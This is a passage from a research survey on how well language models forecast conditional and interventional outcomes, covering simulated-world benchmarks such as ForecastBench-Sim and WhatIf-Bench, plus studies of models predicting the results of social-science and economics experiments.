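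Researchers could use the adjustment formula to extend the checks to causal claims. Suppose an agent accepts the example's figures for weak and sound economies, and also accepts that nothing besides the state of the economy affects both the Fed's choice and the outcome. To be consistent, it must then answer 27% for the case where a lottery forces the cut. This check would catch an agent that answered 37%, but it would not show whether the agent's premises were true.

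Inconsistency still proves that there is an error somewhere, provided the questions really have the logical relation the checker assumes. The forecasts of 50%, 60% and 20% can't all be correct. This check can be done immediately, even for a condition that never occurs, and its result doesn't depend on luck, as a Brier score on a few questions does. However, forecasts of about 45%, 55% and 25% would satisfy the rule, so the check proves only that at least one of the original forecasts is wrong by about five points or more, and it doesn't show which one.

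## Conditional and intervention questions scored in simulated worlds

A grader needs the true probabilities to tell which of an agent's inconsistent forecasts is wrong. Real events can't provide them because history happens only once. Researchers can instead save a simulated world at some point and run it forward from there a thousand times with different random numbers.

To estimate the observational conditional, P(Y | X), they take the runs in which X happened on its own and calculate the share that ended in Y. To estimate the interventional conditional, P(Y | do(X)), they change the saved world so that X happens, run it another thousand times and calculate the same share. The earlier table of a thousand economies was invented, but a simulator with a central bank could produce a similar one from actual runs.

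A simulator can also help researchers study what would have happened in a single past case if one event had been different. The program repeats a history exactly when given the same random numbers, so researchers can change one event and see whether a recession, for example, still occurs. The answer depends partly on how the program uses its random numbers, since one change can alter which number determines which later event.

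In 2017, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced a program to study forecasts of this last kind. After an intelligence failure, reviewers may conclude that analysts would have avoided it by, for example, double-checking their assumptions. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* (2017) explains that lessons about what to do next are very often based on such conclusions. Nobody can rerun the past to check them, so IARPA had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. According to *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), the 2017 plan was for forecasters to read reports of Civilization games played by AI, and for researchers to score their forecasts by rerunning the games.

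### Subtracting the luck

ForecastBench-Sim, published in November 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute, applies the idea to language models and uses three simulators. A strategy game and an epidemic model supply the conditional and intervention questions, and a city-building game tests unconditional forecasts of rare events.

Lee and colleagues use replays to estimate an event's true probability, q, so they can subtract q(1 − q), the part of the average Brier score that comes from luck. This leaves the excess Brier score, which is (f − q)² for a forecast of f. One question in a simulated world is then enough to tell a forecaster who says 70% from one who says 60%, which takes hundreds of questions with real events. If the true probability is 70%, their excess scores are 0 and 0.01. A thousand replays estimate q to within about three percentage points, which is close enough to separate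 the two.

Models may still be unable to achieve an excess score of zero, because the replays start from the complete saved world, while the models read a text report that omits some of it. The strategy game's report, for instance, has no map. Part of every excess score may therefore come from missing information.

Lee and colleagues tested 24 models in September 2026, including Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and much weaker models such as Llama 4 Scout. None is among the strongest models as of December 2026. The models had no search or other tools, and the researchers requested each one's lowest reasoning setting. Claude Fable wrote about 420 tokens of reasoning per epidemic question, and eight models wrote none. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote about 18,000 despite the setting. For most models, the scores therefore reflect quick answers, and a research agent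 with time to calculate might do much better.

In one small check of the effect of reasoning, seven models answered 200 of the strategy game's ordinary questions at one reasoning level higher than before. Five improved, but all seven still did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The check also changed how many questions shared a prompt, so it can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

### One new fact in a strategy game

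FreeCiv is a free game modelled on Civilization, in which rival civilisations found cities, develop technologies, sign treaties and fight wars. Lee and colleagues had the game's own AI play five civilisations in each of eight games. They saved each game at turn 60 and replayed it 1,000 times to turn 210.

A model first reads a report on turn 60 and answers a question, such as whether Ghana and the Sammarinese will reach a cease-fire or armistice by turn 120. It then reads one fact about turns 61 to 90, such as that the Rhenish gained at least four cities, and answers again. The correct second answer is the share of replays with a cease-fire or armistice among those in which the Rhenish gained the cities. The test has 400 cases, each with at least 100 matching replays.

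In the 185 cases where the fact shifted the true probability by more than five points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. The best of Yuan and colleagues' small models did much worse, matching the direction of a human crowd 35% of the time. The comparison favors the newer models, though, because their results exclude cases where the right response was to move little or not at all.

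Despite this, the new fact did not make the forecasts more accurate. When both forecasts were scored against the probability given the fact, the second was on average 0.002 worse than the first. The models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction, but on average they moved them too far, by 18 points when the facts shifted the true probabilities by 7.

A move in the right direction helps only if it is less than twice the distance to the correct answer. Suppose a model starts at 40% and the correct answer, given the fact, is 47%. Moving to 50% cuts the excess (the squared distance from the correct answer) from 0.0049 to 0.0009, but moving to 58% raises it to 0.0121.

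Most first forecasts were much further off than that, which complicates the picture. If f₁ is the first forecast, p the true probability before the fact, Δ the shift the fact causes and d the model's own move, the improvement is

gain = 2d(p − f₁) + 2dΔ − d²

The first term rewards any change to the forecast that corrects the original error, even if the fact gave no reason for it. The middle term rewards changes in the direction the fact supports, and the last penalises large changes. A model can therefore improve its score without understanding the fact, or lower it despite understanding which direction the fact supports.

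Seven of the 24 models gained on average. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained the most (0.016), and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost the most (0.018). The overall average was −0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero with only eight games (95% interval: −0.016 to 0.009).

### Losing to a base rate

After learning the fact, the models had a mean excess Brier score of 0.119, equivalent to being wrong by about 34 percentage points on every question. A simple base rate, which ignores the fact and uses the average probability of the same kind of event in the other seven games, scored 0.064. No model beat this baseline, and the best, o3, scored 0.089.

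This result is weaker evidence against the models' conditional reasoning than it appears, because the base rate drew on information the models lacked. It was computed from thousands of replays from other games, while a model had to guess from one report how often FreeCiv's computer players sign treaties or capture cities. A forecaster who knew the true probability before the conditioning fact was added, and ignored that fact, would have scored 0.015. Most of the models' error therefore came from misjudging the game itself. A fairer comparison would give the models the outcomes of some other games.

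Models with more widely spread forecasts also tended to score worse (the correlation was 0.91). The forecasts of o3 varied least, and those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the worst score, varied most. A model with no information about FreeCiv would score fairly well on this test if its forecasts stayed near the middle.

### Why the most relevant facts did the most harm

Lee and colleagues sorted the cases by how the fact related to the question. The table averages the results for all 24 models.

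| Kind of fact | What the model learns | Cases | Excess after the fact | Gain from the fact | Base rate's excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | News about a civilisation or pair that the question does not concern | 36 | 0.133 | 0.008 | 0.068 |
| Weakly related | A minor event involving the question's subject, such as a change of government | 36 | 0.131 | 0.003 | 0.045 |
| Mechanical | A change in the very quantity the question asks about | 56 | 0.144 | −0.053 | 0.045 |
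| Related quantity | A change in one quantity when the question asks about another | 172 | 0.110 | 0.005 | 0.061 |
| Inferential | An event that bears on the answer only through reasoning, such as a war that may lead to conquest | 100 | 0.110 | 0.010 | 0.084 |

Of the 24 models, all except GPT-5.6 Sol did worse after learning mechanical facts, even though these look like the easiest to use. For example, a model forecasting how many cities a civilisation will have at turn 150 might learn that the civilisation lost three by turn 90. The models' average excess on these questions rose from about 0.09, the lowest of any group, to the highest of any group after the facts were given.

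The models probably treated the news as more decisive than it was. The news gave only the number of cities lost, and a civilisation that lost three may have captured or founded several others. At least 30 turns, and often many more, also remained. When models learned about lost cities but had to forecast something else, such as which of two civilisations would have the higher score, their forecasts improved slightly on average.

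The small gains in the other groups are weak evidence of skill. Models' forecasts improved by 0.008 even after irrelevant facts, which gave little or no reason to revise a forecast. Answering a second time may have corrected some poor first forecasts, and gains of that size in the other groups may have the same cause. The facts were also less varied than the five groups suggest. In 191 of the 400 cases, the fact was that a civilisation had lost at least three cities.

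### Vaccinating a simulated region

The strategy game's facts arose naturally, so they could be symptoms of something else. For example, a civilisation that loses three cities was probably already weak. To ask about interventions, Lee and colleagues used Starsim, a program that simulates the spread of a disease from person to person. They simulated four outbreaks, each in an isolated region of 5,000 people. The outbreaks differed only in how easily the disease spread.

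A model received the state of an outbreak up to day 20 and forecast how many more people would catch the disease by day 40 or day 60. In the intervention version, the prompt added that 25%, 50% or 90% of the population would get a vaccine on day 21. The vaccine cut the chance of infection at each exposure by 95%. The campaign went ahead however bad the outbreak was, so it was no evidence of the outbreak's severity.

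In the mildest outbreak, 431 people had caught the disease by day 20. Without a vaccine, the median number of new infections by day 40 was 1,669. It fell to 863 when 25% of people were vaccinated, 388 at 50%, and 55 at 90%.

The models gave five percentiles for each forecast, which the researchers scored with a version of the continuous ranked probability score, an extension of the Brier score to quantities. They again subtracted the best possible score, then divided the result by 200 people for day 40 and 300 for day 60. An excess of 1 on a day-40 forecast therefore means an avoidable error of 200 people.

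The average excess was 1.08 at 25% coverage, 0.69 at 50% and 0.34 at 90%. DeepSeek V4 Flash left three questions unanswered, and Lee and colleagues did not rank it. All 23 other models beat the score of 2.86 from a forecast that ignored the vaccine. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 0.18, and models rated higher on Epoch AI's capability index generally did better (rank correlation of 0.67).

A baseline that ignores a vaccine preventing most infections is easy to beat. At 25% coverage, where the vaccine had the least effect, four of the weaker models (GPT-5 Nano, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Scout) did worse than this baseline. Comparing each model with its own no-vaccine forecast is more informative. Twenty-two of the 23 models did better than they would have by repeating that forecast, so nearly all of them made some good use of the information about the vaccine.

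### What the epidemic equation shows

Lee and colleagues also compared the models with a standard epidemic equation. It assigns everyone to one of three groups, susceptible, infectious or recovered, and works out each day's changes from the numbers in the report:

new infections per day = 6 × p × I × S/5,000

Each person has six contacts a day, p is the chance of passing on the disease at each contact, I is the number of infectious people and S is the number still susceptible. In the mildest outbreak, p is 3%, and on day 20, 327 people are infectious and 4,569 are susceptible. The equation gives about 54 new infections a day, while about 33 people recover, so the outbreak is still growing. Updating the numbers day by day gives a forecast for day 40 or day 60.

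These forecasts came within 12% of the true median every time. Only 7 of the 24 models beat them, even though the equation gives a single number with no range of uncertainty. The seven were Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash, o3 and GPT-5.4 Nano. The equation used only information in the report, so the other 17 models could have done better with the same information.

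This comparison covers only the outbreaks without a vaccine, so it does not show that most models are worse than an equation at predicting the effects of an intervention. Performance without a vaccine may also be a poor guide to performance with one, because GPT-5.4 Nano had the best score of all without a vaccine but came 18th of 23 with one.

The equation is simple to extend to the vaccine. If half the population is vaccinated, new infections fall to 1 − 0.5 × 0.95 = 52.5% of their former rate. In the mildest outbreak, that is about 28 new infections a day, fewer than the 33 recoveries, so the outbreak starts to shrink. At 25% coverage, there would be about 41 new infections a day, and the outbreak would keep growing. An agent that could run a few lines of code could make the whole forecast this way, and a future version of the benchmark could use that forecast as a stricter standard.

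Even the vaccine scores do not isolate what a model knows about vaccines, because a model may misjudge the outcome by misjudging the outbreak. Asking for the number of infections prevented would separate errors about the vaccine from errors about the outbreak. The test is also narrow, with only four outbreaks of one disease, and the prompt rules out the changes in behaviour and travel that complicate forecasts of real epidemics.

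### Two opposite mistakes about the same vaccine

A side experiment gives more detail on how some models handled the intervention. The models read about two regions, one with more infections by day 20, and predicted which would have more in total by day 40 or day 60. Vaccinating 90% of the leading region always let the other overtake it, while vaccinating only 10% to 20% left the leading region ahead at least 97% of the time.

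The table gives the average excess in bits for five models. A forecast of 50% has an excess of 1 bit when the answer is certain, so an average above 1 bit is worse than always forecasting 50%.

| Model | 90% vaccinated | 10% to 20% vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.004 | 0.038 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.530 | 0.036 |
| GPT-5 | 1.619 | 0.086 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.054 | 0.991 |
| o4-mini | 0.052 | 1.077 |

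GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 answered roughly as if the leading region would stay ahead whatever happened. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini answered as if any vaccination would make it fall behind. Either pattern scores well on one set of questions and badly on the other. GPT-5.6 Sol did well on both, so its answers must have depended to some extent on how many people got the vaccine.

Lee and colleagues leave these questions out of their main results because each set can be answered with a fixed rule about the leading region. The true answers also came from simulation runs that only roughly matched the reported outbreak, and each set has just eight questions. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 wrote no reasoning before answering, so their mistakes may disappear if they can work out the numbers first.

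### The June pilot and its placebo

Five months earlier, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), a pilot of the same benchmark, had tried interventions in FreeCiv itself. The researchers edited the saved game to turn one civilisation into a republic or add 500 gold to its treasury, then let the game continue. They ran only one continuation per question, so the scores still partly depended on luck.

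The researchers compared each model's forecasts before and after it received information about the change, scoring both against what happened in the edited game. All nine models tested, including GPT-5.1, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did better on average with that information. The Brier score improved by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

A model might change its forecast merely because a question begins with "if". To test this, Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a placebo condition that changed nothing. Its Brier score was 0.169 with no condition, 0.165 with the placebo, and 0.360 with the real condition, that the civilisation became a republic. They conclude that the content of the condition caused the change, not the conditional wording alone.

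A score of 0.360 is much worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, which seems to contradict the nine models' gains. Claude Opus 4.5 was not one of the nine, so it may have handled the condition badly. The two results may also measure different things. The nine models' gains compare two forecasts scored in the same edited game. If the placebo test instead scored the ordinary forecasts in the original game and the republic forecasts in the edited one, the republic forecasts may have scored worse because the change of government made the outcomes harder to predict. If the ordinary forecasts would have scored 0.40 in the edited game, for example, 0.360 would be a gain of 0.04, similar to those of the nine models.

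Either way, the placebo test shows that Claude Opus 4.5 reacted to the content of the condition, but not whether it reacted sensibly. Scoring all three sets of forecasts in both games would show whether it did. The researchers describe these interventions as demonstrations, and the November version replaced them with the epidemic questions.

The pilot is also the only version with human forecasters. Ten people answered 24 questions about quantities such as treasuries and city counts, and their combined forecasts did no better than spreading probability evenly over the options. None of the questions were conditional, so there is no human score to compare with the models' conditional forecasts.

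### Repeating an intervention and trying a new one

The prompt in the epidemic questions explains what the vaccine does, but sometimes a forecaster has to learn the effect of an action from past cases. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with 37,665 tasks about data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks.

Each task gives the model a long series of numbers, such as the power a computer uses, along with up to five settings that affect it. The settings occasionally change for a while, and the series responds. The model must forecast the response to one more change. In "Replay" tasks, the settings return to earlier values, while in "Novel" tasks they go beyond any values in the history.

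For example, a computer might draw about 105 watts when idle and more as its processor speeds up. If it normally draws 125 watts, doubling the processor speed roughly doubles the extra 20 watts, for a total of about 147. A model that had learned only that faster processors use more power might double the full 125 watts and predict 250.

Ashok and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at medium and high reasoning effort, alongside time-series forecasting programs. A model's score is the percentage by which its error is lower than that of a forecast that repeats the last value. The table gives results for the two language models at high effort and for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to past data.

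| Forecaster | Replay | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 42.6% |
| Linear regression | 49.0% | −6.7% |

Both language models lost much of their skill when the intervention was new. They still did far better than the regression, so they had learned something about the relationships and weren't just matching the new case to an old one. More reasoning raised Gemini's overall score from 58.2% to 70.0%, but Claude's only from 70.3% to 72.5%.

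On Novel tasks, Claude and Gemini both scored 75% when one setting changed, but 19% and 15% respectively when five changed together. A small specialised program called t0-gamma scored 27% with five. Claude's score on Novel tasks rose from 24% to 58% as the number of past interventions in the history increased from one to 64.

Some of the failures were unavoidable. If the history contains a single intervention that changed five settings at once, nobody can tell how much each one contributed. Longer histories do not always solve this, because all the settings within each intervention push the result in the same direction. Ashok and colleagues include such tasks deliberately, since real planners often face them. They argue that a good forecaster should give a wide range of uncertainty, but they asked the language models for only a single middle estimate, so the models could not give a range.

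The new values were also extreme. Settings rose to at most eight times their normal level in most of the history, but a Novel task could raise them to twenty times. Planners usually ask about smaller changes, which the models may handle better.

The results also don't show how well models understand data centres or traffic. The simulators supplied realistic series, but they often crashed or behaved erratically when the researchers changed the settings, so Ashok and colleagues used fixed formulas to add the effects. They also hid the variable names so that the language models could not use prior knowledge about processors or water pumps, which made the benchmark a test of learning cause and effect from examples alone. Because the researchers chose the interventions themselves, the models did not have to account for hidden common causes.

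### From simulated worlds to real ones

Simulated questions could also be used to train models, because a program can generate new questions and score the answers immediately. Nobody has yet tested whether this training would improve forecasts of real events.

Some evidence suggests that the simulated scores reflect real forecasting ability. Across all the question types in the November version of ForecastBench-Sim, the models' ranking correlated at 0.90 with their ranking on Metaculus's FutureEval and at 0.86 with Prophet Arena, which uses live prediction markets, but at only 0.37 with ForecastBench. However, more capable models tend to do better on any test, and after Lee and colleagues adjusted for general capability, none of the three correlations was clearly different from zero. Most of the question types also had no condition, so the correlations are little evidence about conditional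 forecasting in particular.

The researchers found that models made the same mistake in the FreeCiv game and in historical data, underestimating how far things could grow. In FreeCiv forecasts 150 turns ahead, the outcome exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time, when it should do so at most 25% of the time. Lee and colleagues then had 28 models forecast US measles outbreaks from 1928 to 1962. At 20 weeks ahead, the outcome exceeded the 75th percentile 82% of the time.

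No such check exists for the vaccine forecasts, because the measles records show only what happened in each state and season, not what would have happened in the same outbreak if a quarter of the population had been vaccinated on day 21.

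## Predicting the results of real experiments

The measles records show what happened under only one set of conditions in each outbreak, but a randomized experiment can show what happens under two. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a randomized Swedish trial in which researchers offered one group of people 200 kronor to get a Covid-19 vaccine, then compared their vaccination rate with that of people who got no offer.

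The offer was made at random, so the two groups were alike on average in everything else, including income, health and attitudes to vaccines. The paid group's rate therefore estimates what the rate would have been if everyone had received the offer, and the other group's rate estimates what it would have been if no one had. The difference between the two rates, 4.2 percentage points, estimates the average effect of the payment. Random assignment avoids the confounding that misleads forecasters about rate cuts.

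The estimate depends on who happened to take part. When Batistoni and colleagues recalculated the effect from 60% of the participants, it came to 4.7 points.

### Direction, ranking and size

To predict such a result, a model first reads who took part in the experiment, what each group received and what the researchers measured. Some researchers then ask the model to predict the effect directly. Others have it play the participants one at a time, then estimate the effect as the difference between the simulated groups' average answers.

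Researchers then compare the prediction with the real result in three main ways. Sign accuracy is the share of effects whose direction the model gets right. Correlation shows whether the effects the model predicts to be larger really are larger. Error in size is the distance between the predicted and actual effects. The table below applies all three to invented data for five programmes for raising vaccination, with effects in percentage points.

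| Programme | True effect | Forecaster who doubles every effect | Forecaster who always says 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Text reminder | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Letter from a doctor | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Cash payment | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Home visit | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| Correct signs | | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Correlation with true effects | | 1.00 | None |
| Average error | | 2.8 | 2.0 |

The first forecaster predicts double the true effect each time. These predictions correlate perfectly with the results, but their average error is 2.8 points, the same as if the forecaster had always predicted no effect. The other forecaster knows only that such programmes usually help a little, but predicts the direction of four effects correctly and has a smaller average error.

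Officials choosing one programme should listen to the doubling forecaster, who correctly ranks home visits first. But if a visit costs $30, that forecaster's predictions imply that each extra vaccination costs $250, when it actually costs $500. Halving the forecasts would fix this, but the officials would need results from past experiments to know to do this.

### Good rankings, inflated sizes

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers who ran each experiment had preregistered it, meaning they had filed a plan in advance. GPT-4, a model from 2023 that answers without extended reasoning, simulated how a representative sample would respond to each version of the survey.

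The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), a review of such simulations, reports a correlation of about 0.85 for a 2024 version of the study. Pooled human forecasts were about as accurate. But GPT-4 systematically overestimated effect sizes, much as models in the strategy game moved their forecasts in the right direction but too far.

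Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested 15 megastudies, which compare many interventions in one large experiment. Correlations across their 606 effects were lower, but still comparable to those of pooled experts. The interventions in a megastudy usually share a goal, so a forecaster may have fewer obvious differences to use.

Other sets of experiments gave different correlations. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4's forecasts for one large study of emotions and gender correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. Hullman and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.5 for Cui, Li and Zhou's replication of 156 psychology and management experiments.

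Some of this variation may come from the experiments rather than the models. Effects that differ greatly in size are easier to rank, and the way researchers code effects can also change the correlation. An experiment that compares two wordings of a message may have no natural control group, so the researchers must choose which group to subtract from which. Suppose they reversed the coding for the doctor's letter and the home visit in the invented table, making the true effects −2 and −6. The forecaster who always expects a two-point benefit would now predict −2 for both, and the correlation would rise from nothing to 0.79. A high correlation can therefore come mostly from knowing the direction of each effect.

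### Sizing effects in economics

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked newer models directly for effect sizes. The models read registrations and analysis plans for economics studies, nearly all randomized, whose results first appeared in 2026. They then forecast specific effects, such as how much a change in a shop's prices would raise the chance that a visitor buys something. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

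The models had no search or other tools. Most ran at the extra-high or maximum reasoning setting, and GPT-5.1 ran at high, its top setting. Two of the models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, are close predecessors of the strongest models of December 2026.

Vivalt compared effects on different outcomes, such as wages and test scores, by expressing each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much an outcome varies between people. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. If incomes in a study had a standard deviation of $10,000, that would be an error of $530.

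The table gives average squared errors for the 21 papers released since May 2026. The last column removes the part due to chance in the experiments by subtracting the square of the result's standard error from (forecast − reported effect)² for each question. That column covers only the 19 papers for which Vivalt could obtain standard errors.

| Forecaster | Squared error | After subtracting chance |
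|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| No effect | 0.040 | 0.038 |

After the subtraction, GPT-6 Astra's error was 55% lower than that of a forecaster who always gives the average effect from the other papers. It exaggerated only slightly, since when its forecast was higher by 0.10 standard deviations, the reported effect was higher by about 0.086. The newer models may be better than GPT-4 at judging effect sizes, but Vivalt also gave them more time to reason and asked them for a number instead of having them simulate participants, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. Lowering GPT-6 Astra's reasoning setting to high changed its error by less than 3%.

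The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For every model except GPT-5.1, the ranges contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time. Predictions with wider ranges generally had larger errors.

Questions from the same paper share a population and often an intervention, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of questions. A few papers also account for much of the total error. However, GPT-6 Astra's squared error stays between 0.018 and 0.022 when any one of the 21 papers is left out.

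### Getting only the direction right

Two other studies put less weight on size. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) used 1,261 conclusions from 276 papers in leading economics journals. For each conclusion, such as "receiving housing vouchers reduces quarterly employment rates", Claude 3 Opus wrote a reversed version and one stating no relationship. A GPT model then read the experiment's design and picked one of the three versions.

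GPT-4o was right 78% of the time when told to reason step by step and 75% without that instruction. GPT-4 Turbo scored 76% and 66%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 68% and 61%. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33%. But journals mostly publish positive findings, so a model could usually rule out "no relationship" and score nearly 50% by guessing between the other two.

Chen and colleagues ran each question 20 times. The models chose the right answer almost every time for 71% of the conclusions and almost never for 18%, so asking again would correct few mistakes. Chen and colleagues attribute the mistakes to topics such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, but their analysis offers little support for this. Topic and tone together explained less than 8% of the variation in accuracy, and for GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning the relationship was not statistically significant.

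*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated groups respond to an intervention as human groups do. In the original foreign-policy experiments, 406 groups of equals and 365 groups with a leader discussed three problems in online chatrooms. One problem was whether to take a risky approach to an epidemic, with the options described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. In the simulation, a GPT-4o agent with a profile drawn from the original survey played each member, joined a group chat and then privately gave a decision and a reason.

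The simulated and human effects had the same sign in five of six comparisons. Random guessing would get at least five signs right about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence by itself. Under a stricter rule that also counts whether each effect is statistically significant, four of the six matched. The effect sizes differed significantly in three comparisons.

The discussions may explain one of the agents' wrong predictions. Human groups of equals were more likely to see a military incident as deliberate if people had died in it. The agents treated the question as an exercise in careful inference. They focused on its phrase "without further information", called for caution and gave the deaths little weight.

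### Realistic answers and unrealistic reactions

Simulated participants can give realistic answers and still react incorrectly to a treatment, so judging them by how closely their answers resemble those of real people, as is often done, can be misleading. Suppose average support for a climate policy is 60 out of 100 in a control group and 63 among people who read a persuasive message. A simulation that gives 60 for both groups is close to the real answers but misses the 3-point effect. One that gives 40 and 43 is 20 points too low in both groups, but it gets the effect exactly right because the errors cancel when one average is subtracted from the other.

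*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) shows this problem in a climate experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. The experiment tested 11 interventions, such as telling people how many scientists agree about climate change, against no intervention. Li and Ji had three small, older models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) play each participant. They compared the results with two regressions fitted to people's real answers.

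The models' errors were 1.07 times as large as the regressions' for individual answers, but 2.10 times as large for effects. Across countries, realism was almost unrelated to accuracy about effects (a rank correlation of 0.10).

The most realistic prompt, which showed the model real answers from six similar people, increased the error in predicted effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. A prompt that had the model reason about the person's values and norms reduced that error in eight of nine. Researchers who have not yet run an experiment can test prompts only on the control group, so they would have chosen the realistic prompt.

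The two kinds of accuracy are more closely related than the country comparisons suggest. Each of the 12 groups had only about 80 people in a typical country among the 62, so the measured effects were noisy. If answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, chance alone would put the measured effect about four points from the true one on average. The regressions missed by 4.3 to 4.4 points, so much of their error may be noise. Noise also pulls the correlation of 0.10 towards zero. But it affects the regressions and the models alike, so it does not explain why the models did twice as badly.

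Batistoni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with the Swedish trial and one in rural Ghana. They tested GPT-4o and four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They also trained the open models further on related trials and surveys, on a pilot sample containing 20% of the trial's own participants or villages, or on both. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error on the remaining data, in percentage points.

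| Forecast | Sweden, five effects | Ghana, three effects |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| The pilot's own estimates | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Open models as released | 2.3 to 24.7 | 2.0 to 44.5 |
| Open models trained on related studies | 8.0 to 19.1 | 1.1 to 22.1 |
| Open models trained on the pilot | 2.3 to 3.0 | 6.1 to 13.3 |
| Open models trained on both | 1.3 to 3.3 | 3.8 to 8.3 |

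Training on the pilot brought most of the simulated vaccination rates within sampling error of the real ones, but the models had mostly reproduced the pilot's results. In Sweden, the payment raised vaccination by only 1.6 percentage points among pilot participants. The models trained on them predicted an increase of 1.6 to 2.8 points for everyone else, while the real increase was 4.7. In Ghana, the models mainly learned which pilot villages had high vaccination rates, which was little help in predicting the rates in other villages.

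A model can also predict individuals well without predicting the experiment's effect accurately. Batistoni and colleagues calculate that an effect of five percentage points changes the Brier score by only about 0.002. In Sweden, the models trained on the pilot cut the squared error of individual forecasts by 15% to 17%, but so did a simple regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccines.

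Sign accuracy was just as misleading. The released open models got the direction right in 85% of the Swedish comparisons, despite errors of up to 24.7 points. After training on the pilot, errors fell sharply, but sign accuracy also fell, to 40%. Four of the five real effects were too close to zero for their signs to mean much.

Success would also have been hard to detect in these trials. Sampling noise alone could produce errors of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana, so even a forecast of the true effects might have looked no better than a forecast of no effect.

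Zhu and colleagues' results also fit the argument. Giving GPT-4o a detailed profile of each participant corrected its prediction about whether people judge a proposal by which country wrote it, but the distribution of its answers on the same task moved slightly further from the distribution of human answers.

None of this contradicts the better results, because Ashokkumar and colleagues compared simulated effects with measured effects, as Li and Ji recommend, and Vivalt's models did not simulate anyone. The argument applies to people who assume that lifelike answers mean the effects will be right too. Even the answers may not be lifelike, since Smith found in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) that simulated survey respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups.

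### Memory of published results

A model trained on a paper may repeat the paper's result instead of predicting it. GPT-4o estimated the effect of the Swedish payment at 4.2 points, exactly the published figure, and its training data are recent enough to include the paper. But models don't always reproduce results from their training data. The training data for OLMo 2, one of the open models, are public and include the Swedish trial, and OLMo 2 did not reproduce the trial's results.

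Ashokkumar and colleagues found that correlations remained high for studies that nobody had published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff. This is the best evidence that memory does not explain their main result. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o did best on papers published in 2024, after its official cutoff of October 2023. This is weaker evidence because economists often circulate working papers for years before a journal publishes them.

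Zhu and colleagues used experiments published in 2022, well before GPT-4o's release. Their epidemic problem also closely follows one from 1981 that appears in many psychology textbooks. This may partly explain why the agents succeeded on it in both kinds of group.

Vivalt searched talks, abstracts and news reports for earlier disclosures of results, excluded papers that had any, and asked the models to say if they recalled a result. The models recalled some results from the excluded papers but none from the papers in the sample. If leaked results had driven the accuracy, GPT-6 Astra, whose knowledge runs to April 2026, should have had a clear advantage over Claude Opus 4.6, whose training data end in August 2025. But their errors on papers from May onwards were almost the same.

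### Betting that the hypothesis was right

Researchers usually test interventions they expect to work, and journals prefer to publish positive results. A model could therefore score well by working out what the researchers hoped to find and predicting it.

The replication of 156 experiments suggests that models do something like this. According to Hullman and colleagues, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Some of these false positives may occur because simulated participants tend to vary less than real ones, which can make even a tiny difference statistically significant. A high hit rate on positive findings means little without the false positive rate on null results.

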